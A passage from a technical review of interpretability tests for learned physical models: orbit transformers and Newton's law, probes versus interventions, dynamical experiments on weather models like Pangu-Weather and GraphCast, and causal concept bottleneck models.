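The test is easiest to follow with a few discrete states. Imagine a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and see which labels it gives to new ones. They do this for 100 random labellings. If φ(x) is the position that sequence x leads to and m(x) is the fine-tuned network's label, the two scores are

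respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

A network that labels everything 1 gets a perfect score for respecting states and zero for distinguishing them. Two different positions get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner could not reach 1 on the second score. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no information.

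On the five-position line, a transformer that always predicted a legal move scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. On the board game Othello, another transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was especially likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. A model can predict a legal move without distinguishing such boards.

However, these scores can miss useful knowledge. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, so by this measure training on games had not helped. But when the transformers had to learn which player had more tiles on the board, the one trained on games reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

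Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers measure how similar two predictions are instead of whether they match:

similarity of x and x′ = −(average of (m(x) − m(x′))² over the fine-tuning datasets)

They compare this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer's similarities did not match the oracle's, as they would have if it generalised from Newton's state. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

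### Five wrong formulas for gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program to search for formulas that describe its predictions in each of five samples of 1,000.

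| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three do not include the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

The experiment shows that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, but it does not establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set, so the network was applying one function throughout. If that function follows no simple law, a formula search can easily find a different expression for each sample.

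Part of the task may also have been impossible, because a network that sees only positions usually cannot infer a planet's mass. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a star. The oracle received the mass directly. The researchers reduced this problem by adding two true force values from each test orbit to the training data. Two other tests largely avoid it. In the solar system test, they rescaled the forces on each planet to remove the effect of its mass. In the other, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The results were poor in both tests, and the second produced a force proportional to m₁/exp(r).

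### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. Each of the 7,000 bins begins training with its own random list of numbers, so the network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot calculate distances, and therefore forces. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly and must have represented them more accurately somewhere.

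The researchers trained new transformers that receive coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up quickly when these networks predicted many steps ahead, so the researchers added noise to the past positions during training, which made the networks less sensitive to their own errors. With the right amount of noise, they predicted better than networks that used bins.

The researchers then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation, and reported the best result from any layer.

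| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force, R² | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Ellipse, R² | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicted positions | Higher | Lower |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The difference is real but one of degree, because each network also contains a fair approximation of the other account's quantities. This is unsurprising, because two positions nearly determine the ellipse when every star has the same mass. The evidence also comes only from probes, which can't show whether the networks use the quantities they contain.

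The Keplerian network is not clearly a failure, since it predicts undisturbed orbits better than the Newtonian one. This is probably because a hundred noisy positions determine an ellipse more precisely than two determine a velocity. If each coordinate has noise of 0.1 and the positions are 0.2 time units apart, each component of the estimated velocity is typically off by about 0.7, on an orbit where the planet's speed is 1. The network also agrees with an established expert model, Kepler's. Nothing in its training could have favored Newton's model over Kepler's, because no planet in the data was ever disturbed.

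It would not help someone predict what happens after a collision, or if the star lost half its mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle situations unlike its training data. They did not test this, but an easy test would be to change a planet's velocity halfway through a sequence and count how many positions each network needs before its predictions recover.

### The same question for a spring

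A mass on a spring, or harmonic oscillator, is a simpler system with the same ambiguity. Its position is x(t) = A sin(ωt + φ), where A is the size of the swing, ω sets its speed and φ its starting point. A network could predict the motion by estimating these three numbers and continuing the curve, much as Kepler's account continues an ellipse. Or it could use a local rule, which for an oscillator is exact:

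next x = 2cos(ωΔt) × (current x) − (previous x)

Both methods give identical predictions until something strikes the mass.

The local rule contains ω, which depends on the spring's stiffness and the mass. If ω varies between sequences, the network needs at least three positions to infer it. The same applies to gravity when the star's mass varies. All the stars in Liu and colleagues' orbits have the same mass, so two positions are enough to apply Newton's law. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a network with a context of two could not infer the strength of the pull. A Newtonian network would need a longer history for those data, so context length alone would no longer distinguish the two accounts.

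Liu and colleagues used oscillators to study how networks learn a map of space from bins. With D training tokens and V bins, the share of the variation in position that a linear readout missed was

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the missing share by 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by only 2.2. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, extra data eventually helped little, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal. Coarse bins also limit prediction accuracy, so the best number is a compromise.

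### Does fine-tuning destroy what it tests?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the orbit experiment, which is that fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result may be due to damage from fine-tuning rather than to what the network had learned. They repeated the experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and compared several ways to obtain the force, using 50 test sets outside the training range.

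| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning left the early layers almost unchanged, but activations in the deeper layers no longer resembled the originals. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not fall. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could fit the data with shortcuts and lost more general information.

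In another experiment, fine-tuning was misleading in the opposite direction. A network trained to simulate supernovae made poor predictions, and a linear probe on its activations estimated internal energy with an average error of 140%. After fine-tuning, the error was 18%. The network apparently learned the energy during fine-tuning, so a good result afterward doesn't prove that a network had learned the quantity beforehand.

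The result for orbits stands, although the objection is sound in general. The narrow data match only Vafa and colleagues' solar system test. Their five formulas were wrong even though they came from thousands of systems whose stars had different masses. Internò and colleagues' comparison also seems to have changed the data along with the method, because the linear probe learned from varied systems and the fine-tuned network learned from data with a single stellar mass. Training both on the same labels would show how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning itself.

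The linear probe also did not recover Newton's law cleanly. The best formula for its predictions was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and the main term contained neither mass. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. For the real planets, the correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus, and the predicted force on Uranus was off by about 70%.

The two teams also ask different questions, so both results could be correct. The network could contain most of what it needs to calculate the force, which a linear probe can detect, but not use that information when fine-tuned on a new task.

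### Teaching a network the force

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a third set of orbit transformers, trained on 100,000 simulated systems. Some of these networks predict how a planet moves relative to its star, and they forecast well. But when the researchers froze four of them and trained linear probes for acceleration, the probes' errors were between 0.987 and 0.994, where always predicting zero acceleration scores 1. A frozen network can therefore predict orbits without containing a force that a linear probe can find.

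Fine-tuning did better here. The researchers measured how closely the direction of the predicted forces matched the true direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation on average. One network scored 0.21 with a frozen probe for acceleration, and 0.54 after fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit. The probe's test was harder, because it had to work on new systems, while the fine-tuned network only had to work on new positions along orbits it had seen. Stars in these data also varied about a hundredfold in mass, which makes acceleration harder to infer from position. Still, Internò and colleagues found the reverse, so neither method is reliably better at revealing a force.

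The researchers also tried to teach the networks physics directly. During training, some networks had to output an extra quantity alongside the next position. After training, they predicted 128 steps without help. The table gives the average squared error in the planet's position over three training runs, in squared astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun).

| Extra quantity during training | Position error | Standard deviation between runs |
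|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| Force | 4.88 | 6.28 |
| Angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.07 |

There is no sign that the force labels helped, though runs varied so much that the labels may not have done any harm either. Angular momentum labels improved every matched run, including all five in a later comparison. A planet's angular momentum around its star is constant, which is equivalent to Kepler's law of equal areas. The label that helped therefore describes a regularity of the whole orbit, not the cause of the motion at each moment.

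Some of the benefit may have come from extra information in the angular momentum labels, since calculating angular momentum requires the planet's velocity and the masses. When Christou and colleagues gave both kinds of network these values as inputs, the error was 0.23 without the labels and 0.14 with them, and the labels helped in only three of five runs. In either case, training a network to report a physical quantity did not guarantee that its forecasts would use it.

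### Quantities that are readable but unused

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, test this difference. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next angle and velocity from the current ones. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. To find out whether the network used this information, they applied an interchange intervention, which replaces the component of the activations along the probe's energy direction with its value from another state of the pendulum, the donor. This changes the activations a to a + u(u·a′ − u·a), where a′ are the donor's activations and u is the unit vector in the probe's direction. They did this for many pairs of states and correlated the change in output with the difference in energy.

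For the network's own prediction of the next state, the correlation was −0.01. The researchers then trained a new readout on the same activations to give the pendulum's turning point, which depends on its energy. The same replacement moved this readout closely in line with the donor's energy, with a correlation of +0.97.

They repeated the test on other systems, including an electrical circuit that obeys the same equation as a mass on a spring. The largest network was Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained to simulate fluids and other physical systems.

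| System and quantity | Linear probe, R² | Effect on own prediction | Effect on new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Oscillating circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Orbit, angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

The network could use energy even if the correlation is near zero. For example, more energy might raise the predicted velocity of pendulums swinging right and lower it for those swinging left, so the effects would cancel. Reporting the absolute size of each change would settle whether the network uses energy.

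The +0.97 is also less surprising because the researchers added a readout and trained it to output a quantity that depends on energy, so the readout needed information about energy. The original network did not start to use energy. A more cautious estimate for the pendulum was +0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28). Networks trained separately on a simulated wave give better evidence that the training goal matters. A linear probe for energy had an R² of 0.13 in the network trained to predict the next state and 0.99 in the one trained to predict energy.

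The pendulum's angle and velocity already determine its next state, so a network that receives both has no reason to calculate energy. One can object that this makes the whole result trivial. Liao and Cao reply that a trivial difference could not predict how well a network generalises. They trained 12 networks on a task with a misleading shortcut, and in all 12 a linear probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly. Six networks used the quantity little and relied on the shortcut, and their accuracy fell to 14% outside the training range. The other six used the quantity and stayed at 100%. Liao and Cao's measure of how much a network used the quantity had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. Because the two groups were so distinct, this correlation shows little more than that the measure could tell them apart, which the linear probe could not do. The task was built to contain a shortcut,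 so the measure still needs to be tested on networks trained for ordinary purposes.

A physicist would find a useful point in this objection. The equation for a pendulum of length 1 is dω/dt = −g sin θ, where θ is the angle, ω its rate of change and g the strength of gravity. Energy does not appear in it. Energy stays constant as a consequence of the equation, and calculating the next state does not require it. A network that makes its predictions without using energy is therefore consistent with the equation, and a network that did use energy would be the one to investigate. The same test could be much more informative for Liu and colleagues' transformers, because Newton's account uses the force at every step. If the network with a context of two is Newtonian, overwriting the force should change the predicted path accordingly.

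A quantity that a network does not use can still reveal errors in its dynamics. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained three copies of the world model DreamerV3 on video of a frictionless pendulum. He searched their latent variables for a quantity that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. The search used no definition of energy, but in all three copies the quantity it found had a correlation of about 0.97 with energy. In models trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, the search found nothing comparable.

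In Bao's search, untrained copies of the model gave correlations of up to 0.91, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a model has learned something. Internò and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.91 for the force, using a linear probe. They compared it with a probe on the raw positions but not with one on an untrained network. Bao's search was more flexible than a linear probe, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but without the untrained control it is unclear how much of Internò and colleagues' correlation comes from training.

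When the trained models predicted without new images, the energy-like quantity drifted. Bao adjusted the latent variables at each step to bring this quantity back towards its starting value, which reduced the prediction error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5%. Doing the same with a random quantity usually made the predictions much worse. In one of the three models, however, 3 of 20 random quantities did better than the energy-like one, so that model's improvement may have had little to do with energy.

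## Testing weather models with a meteorologist's experiments

A meteorologist can test a learned weather model by disturbing the atmosphere it starts from, running it, and comparing the result with what her theory predicts. If F is the model's rule for one time step, x the starting state and d the disturbance, the model's response after n steps is

response = Fⁿ(x + d) − Fⁿ(x)

where Fⁿ means applying F n times. The model agrees with her about this disturbance if the response has the direction, speed and shape that her theory predicts.

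The meteorologist applies the disturbance and measures the response in physical quantities such as wind and temperature, so she doesn't need the network's activations or an alignment map. Because the test doesn't examine activations, it cannot show how the network computes its response. It also covers only the disturbances she tries.

### Four classical experiments

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather. They wanted to know whether it had learned atmospheric dynamics or only patterns that keep forecast errors small. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance takes time to affect distant places. Nothing in the model's training enforces this, so they expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once.

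They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Pangu-Weather would normally change this average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average]

Here N is one step of the model. Without a disturbance the state stays constant, so any change is a response.

| Disturbance | What theory predicts | What Pangu-Weather did |
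|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C per day in part of the tropics | Winds converge along the equator, rotating flows form on both sides of it, and waves spread towards the poles | All three appeared; the waves kept growing for 20 days and were stronger in the winter hemisphere |
| A winter low at high altitude over the western North Pacific | A surface storm forms to its east, and the disturbance spreads downstream | A storm formed to its east within two days, and smaller ones followed; in summer, storms were much weaker |
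| A low at one altitude, with no matching wind | Air moves towards the low, then turns until it flows around it | The wind turned in this way over about six hours |
| A weak low over the Atlantic in late summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it starts strong enough and the air is moist | Lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify but stronger ones did; a strong one in completely dry air decayed |

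The experiment with the unmatched low tests geostrophic balance. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low pressure, but the earth's rotation deflects it, to the right in the northern hemisphere. The deflecting force grows with the wind's speed. When it cancels the pressure force, the wind blows along lines of equal pressure instead of across them. Meteorologists often describe pressure by the height at which it falls to a fixed value, such as 500 hPa, so a dip in that height is a low. The balanced wind is

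wind speed = (g/f) × slope of the height

where g is the strength of gravity and f measures the effect of rotation at that latitude. At 40° north, a slope of 100 metres in 1,000 kilometres gives a wind of about 10 metres per second.

Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa height by up to 100 metres and left everything else unchanged. After one hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six hours it was nearly parallel to the lines of equal height. By then the low had also shrunk from 100 metres deep to 58. The earth's rotation turns a pendulum at this latitude by 90 degrees in about nine hours, so the timing is plausible. When they repeated the experiment at the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

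This is probably the best evidence of the four. Outside the tropics, real lows nearly always have matching winds, so the training data offered few examples of this adjustment to copy. Storms and hurricanes are common in the data, so a network could imitate their usual development, and it could learn that hurricanes don't occur in dry air without learning why. The adjustment results from networks trained separately for steps of one, three and six hours also fit together as stages of one process.

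The agreement is mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam compared the responses with published research but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes a more quantitative test of NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with learned components. It scores the model's responses to storms and warmer seas against observations and physics-based models.

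### How fast tiny errors grow

Pangu-Weather does badly in another experiment, which starts many forecasts from almost identical states and measures how quickly they separate. In the atmosphere, tiny errors first grow in small, fast processes such as thunderstorms, then spread to larger scales. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, unlike in a simple chaotic system such as the logistic map, where small errors grow at the same average rate whatever their size. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends forecasts by less than the last, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect.

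Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, measured how much the winds varied between such forecasts. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the version of Pangu-Weather that predicts 24 hours at a time, these errors grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. Larger errors grew similarly in both kinds of model.

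This explains how Pangu-Weather can pass the classical experiments and fail this one. Hakim and Masanam mostly used disturbances the size of real weather systems and looked for large patterns that ERA5 records well. The butterfly effect depends on processes that are too small or too fast for the training data to capture. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, and a network with a 24-hour step learns nothing about the hours in between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that such a network learns the average effect of small processes on large ones, but not how the small processes amplify errors. If so, the missing butterfly effect is also one reason Pangu-Weather's forecasts are accurate.

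The other versions of Pangu-Weather support this explanation. With a one-hour step, tiny errors grew quickly, and the smallest grew fastest, but forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. However, the one-hour network needs 24 steps to predict a day, so its own errors can accumulate over more steps. It also produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and the researchers do not claim that it shows the true butterfly effect.

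An experiment with a much simpler system, the two-scale Lorenz 96 equations, gives clearer evidence. The equations have 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step. Networks trained on only the slow variables mostly lacked the rapid growth even when they were trained on every time step, so step length alone cannot explain the difference.

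Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. A physics-based model fails quickly when run backwards, because friction smooths out differences as time runs forward and magnifies them in reverse. A network trained on ERA5 was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past and 9.1 days into the future. It had apparently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

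### Energy and balance

Many newer models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 five-day forecasts from each of four such models with forecasts from IFS-ENS, a physics-based system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Three of the models, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast, learn entirely from data. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, is a version of NeuralGCM.

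At scales of 4,000 kilometres and above, the forecasts separated at realistic rates. At 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS began with less than a tenth of the variation in IFS-ENS, and this variation should have grown rapidly but did not. The other three began with about as much variation as is possible at that scale, so it could not have grown rapidly. The study's evidence of a missing butterfly effect at this scale therefore comes only from NeuralGCM-ENS.

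The researchers also examined how energy moves between scales by measuring how the wind's energy at each scale had changed after four and a half days. Large-scale air flow behaves roughly like a two-dimensional fluid, in which small eddies pass energy to larger ones.

| Model | Change in energy below about 400 km | Amount of energy at small scales |
|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | Falls | Reference |
| NeuralGCM-ENS | Falls, but less | Too low below about 570 km |
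| FourCastNet 3 | Stays about the same | Realistic |
| AIFS-ENS and GenCast | Rises | Realistic |

The only model that showed the expected transfer had too little energy, while the other three had a realistic amount. Chen and colleagues suspect that AIFS-ENS and GenCast gain energy because the noise they add to create different forecasts is unrelated from place to place. For NeuralGCM-ENS, they point to a part of training that ignored scales below about 500 kilometres. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021, so other weather might give different results. A fall in small-scale energy is only indirect evidence of transfer, because friction or numerical smoothing could also remove energy.

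Learned models can also violate geostrophic balance. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) examines forecasts of Storm Poly. At every phase of the storm, the learned model's winds departed from balance much more than those of a physics-based forecast. Smoothing the fields removed most of the difference. This is compatible with Hakim and Masanam's result, because a model can have the right large-scale balance and still contain small-scale noise. The balanced wind depends on the slope of the height, so small height errors over short distances can change it greatly. At 40° north, an error of one metre between points 10 kilometres apart changes it by about 10 metres per second.

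Training can affect balance as well. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compares two learned systems over 30-day forecasts. Both generally stayed near balance, but the one with constrained latent variables did so more steadily. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of conservation, energy at different scales and dynamical relationships in one set of tools, so developers can check these properties alongside forecast errors.

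### Physically consistent but wrong

A forecast that satisfies geostrophic balance can still be wrong, as can a model that conserves energy. For example, the forecast could move a storm at half its true speed. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that wrong models can pass unless the laws tested completely determine the dynamics.

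The researchers therefore tested whether forecasts preserve conditional dependencies found in ERA5. Experts chose the quantities, including winds and the activity of very large atmospheric waves. The researchers then searched 46 winters for conditions that predict an index of the circulation around the Arctic over the next ten days. The index was nearly neutral on all 772 starting dates, so its starting value could not explain how it changed afterward. They kept 672 relationships that held up when they divided the winters in different ways.

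The table shows errors for three learned models run from the same dates. The errors are averaged over days 6 to 10, and index errors are in standard deviations.

| | GraphCast | FengWu | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index error, all 672 relationships | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Index error, strong shifts to negative values | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Temperature error, °C | 2.29 | 1.76 | 2.17 |

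FengWu forecast temperature best, but Pangu-Weather reproduced the relationships best, even though it does not reproduce the butterfly effect. The 672 relationships share the same starting dates, so they amount to far fewer than 672 independent tests. Some also depend on up to 30 days of earlier weather, which the models do not receive. Lassen and colleagues stress that the relationships are predictive and may not be causal.

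In *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, Fang and Mengaldo (2025) reached a similar conclusion with two measures that don't require choosing physical quantities. One measures how complex the system's behaviour is near a given state, and the other measures how quickly the system leaves that state. Across several systems, the model with the smallest forecast error did not always match these properties best. In forecasts of sea-level pressure, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast tended to make the atmosphere too simple, and the range of behaviour narrowed as the forecasts went further ahead.

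### Looking for cyclones inside the network

Several researchers have studied weather networks with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applies one to the middle layer of GraphCast. At each location, the autoencoder replaces 512 activations with at most 32 of 4,096 features. Feature 3243 is active mainly where there are tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Other features track the extent of sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice.

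As the orbit networks showed, a network doesn't necessarily use a quantity that a researcher can read from it. To test whether GraphCast uses feature 3243, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature while the model predicted Hurricane Ida. Increasing it strengthened the predicted storm and reducing it weakened the storm, while the path stayed roughly the same. The largest increase, 50%, produced an unrealistic runaway storm.

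They also checked the balance of forces around the hurricane's eye:

g × (slope of the height) = v²/r + fv

where v is the speed of the wind around the eye and r the distance from it. For moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure changed together in a way that kept this balance. The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects GraphCast's forecasts of hurricanes. The balance is harder to interpret, because later layers may correct unrealistic fields whatever caused them.

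In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) found a feature for European heatwaves in another weather model, SONNY. Adding to this feature during forecasts of the June 2019 heatwave raised the predicted temperature by up to 1.4 °C on average across western Europe, and by more than 3 °C in parts of France and Spain. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. Cheon interprets this as a sign that the feature measures a heatwave's intensity, but small changes to any smooth network tend to have proportional effects.

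A single feature may also be the wrong unit to study. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast's features with 205 real cyclones. Information about a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure pattern was spread over several features, some of which carried more than one of these. Across five sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, the best features for position differed, with typical F1 scores from 0.35 to 0.51, but the information was spread in a similar way. A meteorologist should therefore be cautious about treating feature 3243 as GraphCast's own variable for cyclones.

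The physical meaning of features was even less clear in a model of fluids. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters, as it predicted layers of fluid sliding past each other. They looked for features that follow enstrophy, a measure of the total spin in the flow. The best feature correlated with it at 0.85, but about 10% of the 22,528 features passed their significance test. That test compared each feature with shuffled enstrophy values. Features and enstrophy both change gradually over time, so chance correlations are larger than this comparison suggests.

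Early in two of the simulations, the same features marked the same regions of the flow. Later, features no longer responded consistently to similar whirls. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether Walrus represents the later flow in an unfamiliar way or their method failed to follow it. They examined only one layer.

A clear cyclone feature is a variable, and finding it doesn't reveal the mechanism that sets its value from, say, the warmth of the sea and the moisture of the air. Liu and colleagues found a hint of such a mechanism in GraphCast. In the first half of its layers, the best position features matched a cyclone's current location, while in later layers they better matched its location six hours later. This suggests where in the network the cyclone is moved forward, but not what determines its path.

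Cheon proposes that one feature in an early layer activates the heatwave feature and another suppresses it. The evidence is two correlations, 0.90 and −0.90. These could also arise if all three features responded to the same weather. Changing the early features would help distinguish the two explanations.

A similar experiment could test part of a hurricane's mechanism in GraphCast. A researcher could remove the moisture from the air, as Hakim and Masanam did, and check whether the cyclone feature weakens along with the storm. She could then restore the feature to its original value while leaving the air dry. If the storm recovered, moisture would affect it at least partly through that feature. If it did not, moisture would probably affect the storm in some other way.

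## Building the expert's model into the network

The tests so far start with a trained network. An engineer can also build the expert's model into the network or train the network to follow it. The physician could supply her causal graph, a working version of her whole model, or her differential equations, and there is a method for each. The resulting network contains her mechanism in some form, but not every method forces the network to rely on it.

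### Concepts linked by a causal graph

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network estimates a set of named concepts, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis", and a second function predicts the target from those concepts. In the standard design, every concept has an arrow directly to the target. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model could connect both smoking and coughing to lung cancer, which wrongly suggests that a patient could lower her risk by coughing less.

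Their alternative, C²BM, arranges the concepts in a causal graph. An expert can supply the graph, or an automatic procedure can build it in two steps:

1. An algorithm called GES searches for the graphs that best fit the data. It returns a Markov equivalence class, in which some links have no direction.
2. A language model reads relevant documents and decides whether to give each undirected link a direction or delete it. It answers each question ten times, and the most common answer wins.

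Predictions then follow the arrows. For each concept, the network turns the input X into a list of numbers. If a concept has no causes in the graph, the network predicts it from that list. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes, rescaled to give a probability:

Vᵢ = Σ θᵢⱼ(X) Vⱼ

Another network calculates the weights θ from the concept's list of numbers, so the weights can differ between patients. Training maximises the sum of log p(Vᵢ | its causes, X) over all concepts and cases, so every concept needs a label.

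De Felice and colleagues tested the model on data simulated from published graphs. Its accuracy was similar to that of an ordinary neural network, for example 71.4% against 71.0% on "Asia", a small model of lung disease. The table shows how many links were wrong in each graph.

| Source of the data (true links) | Standard concept model | GES alone | GES and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (8) | 11 | 3 | 1 |
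| Sachs protein network (17) | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (52) | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm, patient monitoring (46) | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder, weather (66) | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on the protein network, but its documents for that network included the original paper by Sachs and colleagues, so it could look up much of the answer. Without documents, it left 12 links wrong instead of 7. This is good evidence that a language model can retrieve an expert consensus, but weak evidence that it can work out an unpublished graph.

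The researchers also replaced the model's estimates of some concepts with the correct values. In C²BM, correcting one concept changes every concept downstream of it, and accuracy on those downstream concepts improved with fewer corrections than in other models. Another test used photographs of faces and an invented hiring rule, in which attractive applicants count as qualified and qualified applicants with a pointy nose get the job. When the researchers held "qualified" constant, changing "attractive" had no effect on C²BM's hiring prediction. In two versions of the standard design, the effect was 12% and 22%.

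The zero follows from the design, because the graph has no other path from "attractive" to "hired". But the photograph still determines the weights, so an attractive face could influence the decision without going through the "attractive" concept.

### Information that bypasses the graph

Suppose engineers build a C²BM with the physician's graph, and leave out the final rescaling for simplicity. Its rule for damage is θ(X) × inflammation. The patient's record X can include her treatment, so the network could learn the weight

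θ(X) = h(X) / inflammation

where h is any function of the record. Inflammation then cancels out, and predicted damage is h(X). The diagram has a single arrow from inflammation to damage, but the network can use treatment directly.

De Felice and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that C²BM can approximate any function from the input to any concept, whatever the graph. They also altered the graphs at random by adding, removing and reversing links. Accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between graphs with 5% of their links altered and graphs with all of them altered. In another test, they removed every concept from the Asia data except smoking and the target, breathlessness. A standard concept model's accuracy fell to 56%, but C²BM still reached 70.8%, so most of the information it used to predict breathlessness must have come through the weights.

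De Felice and colleagues describe this as robustness, which is reasonable if the goal is forecasting. But it also means that high accuracy is not evidence that the physician's graph is correct.

The C²BM paper claims that a good approximation of the true functions, together with the graph, is enough for reliable interventions. The damage example gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a patient has inflammation of 4 and damage of 10. Under the physician's rule, damage := inflammation + N3, the patient's noise term is 6, so raising inflammation to 5 would raise damage to 11. C²BM can fit the same patient with a weight of 2.5, which would give damage of 12.5. To reveal the difference, the physician has to try values the patient does not have, because correcting the model's mistakes only supplies the patient's real values.

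Information can also escape through the concepts' own values, as in the earlier examples of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates leakage about the target from leakage about other concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the first kind as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

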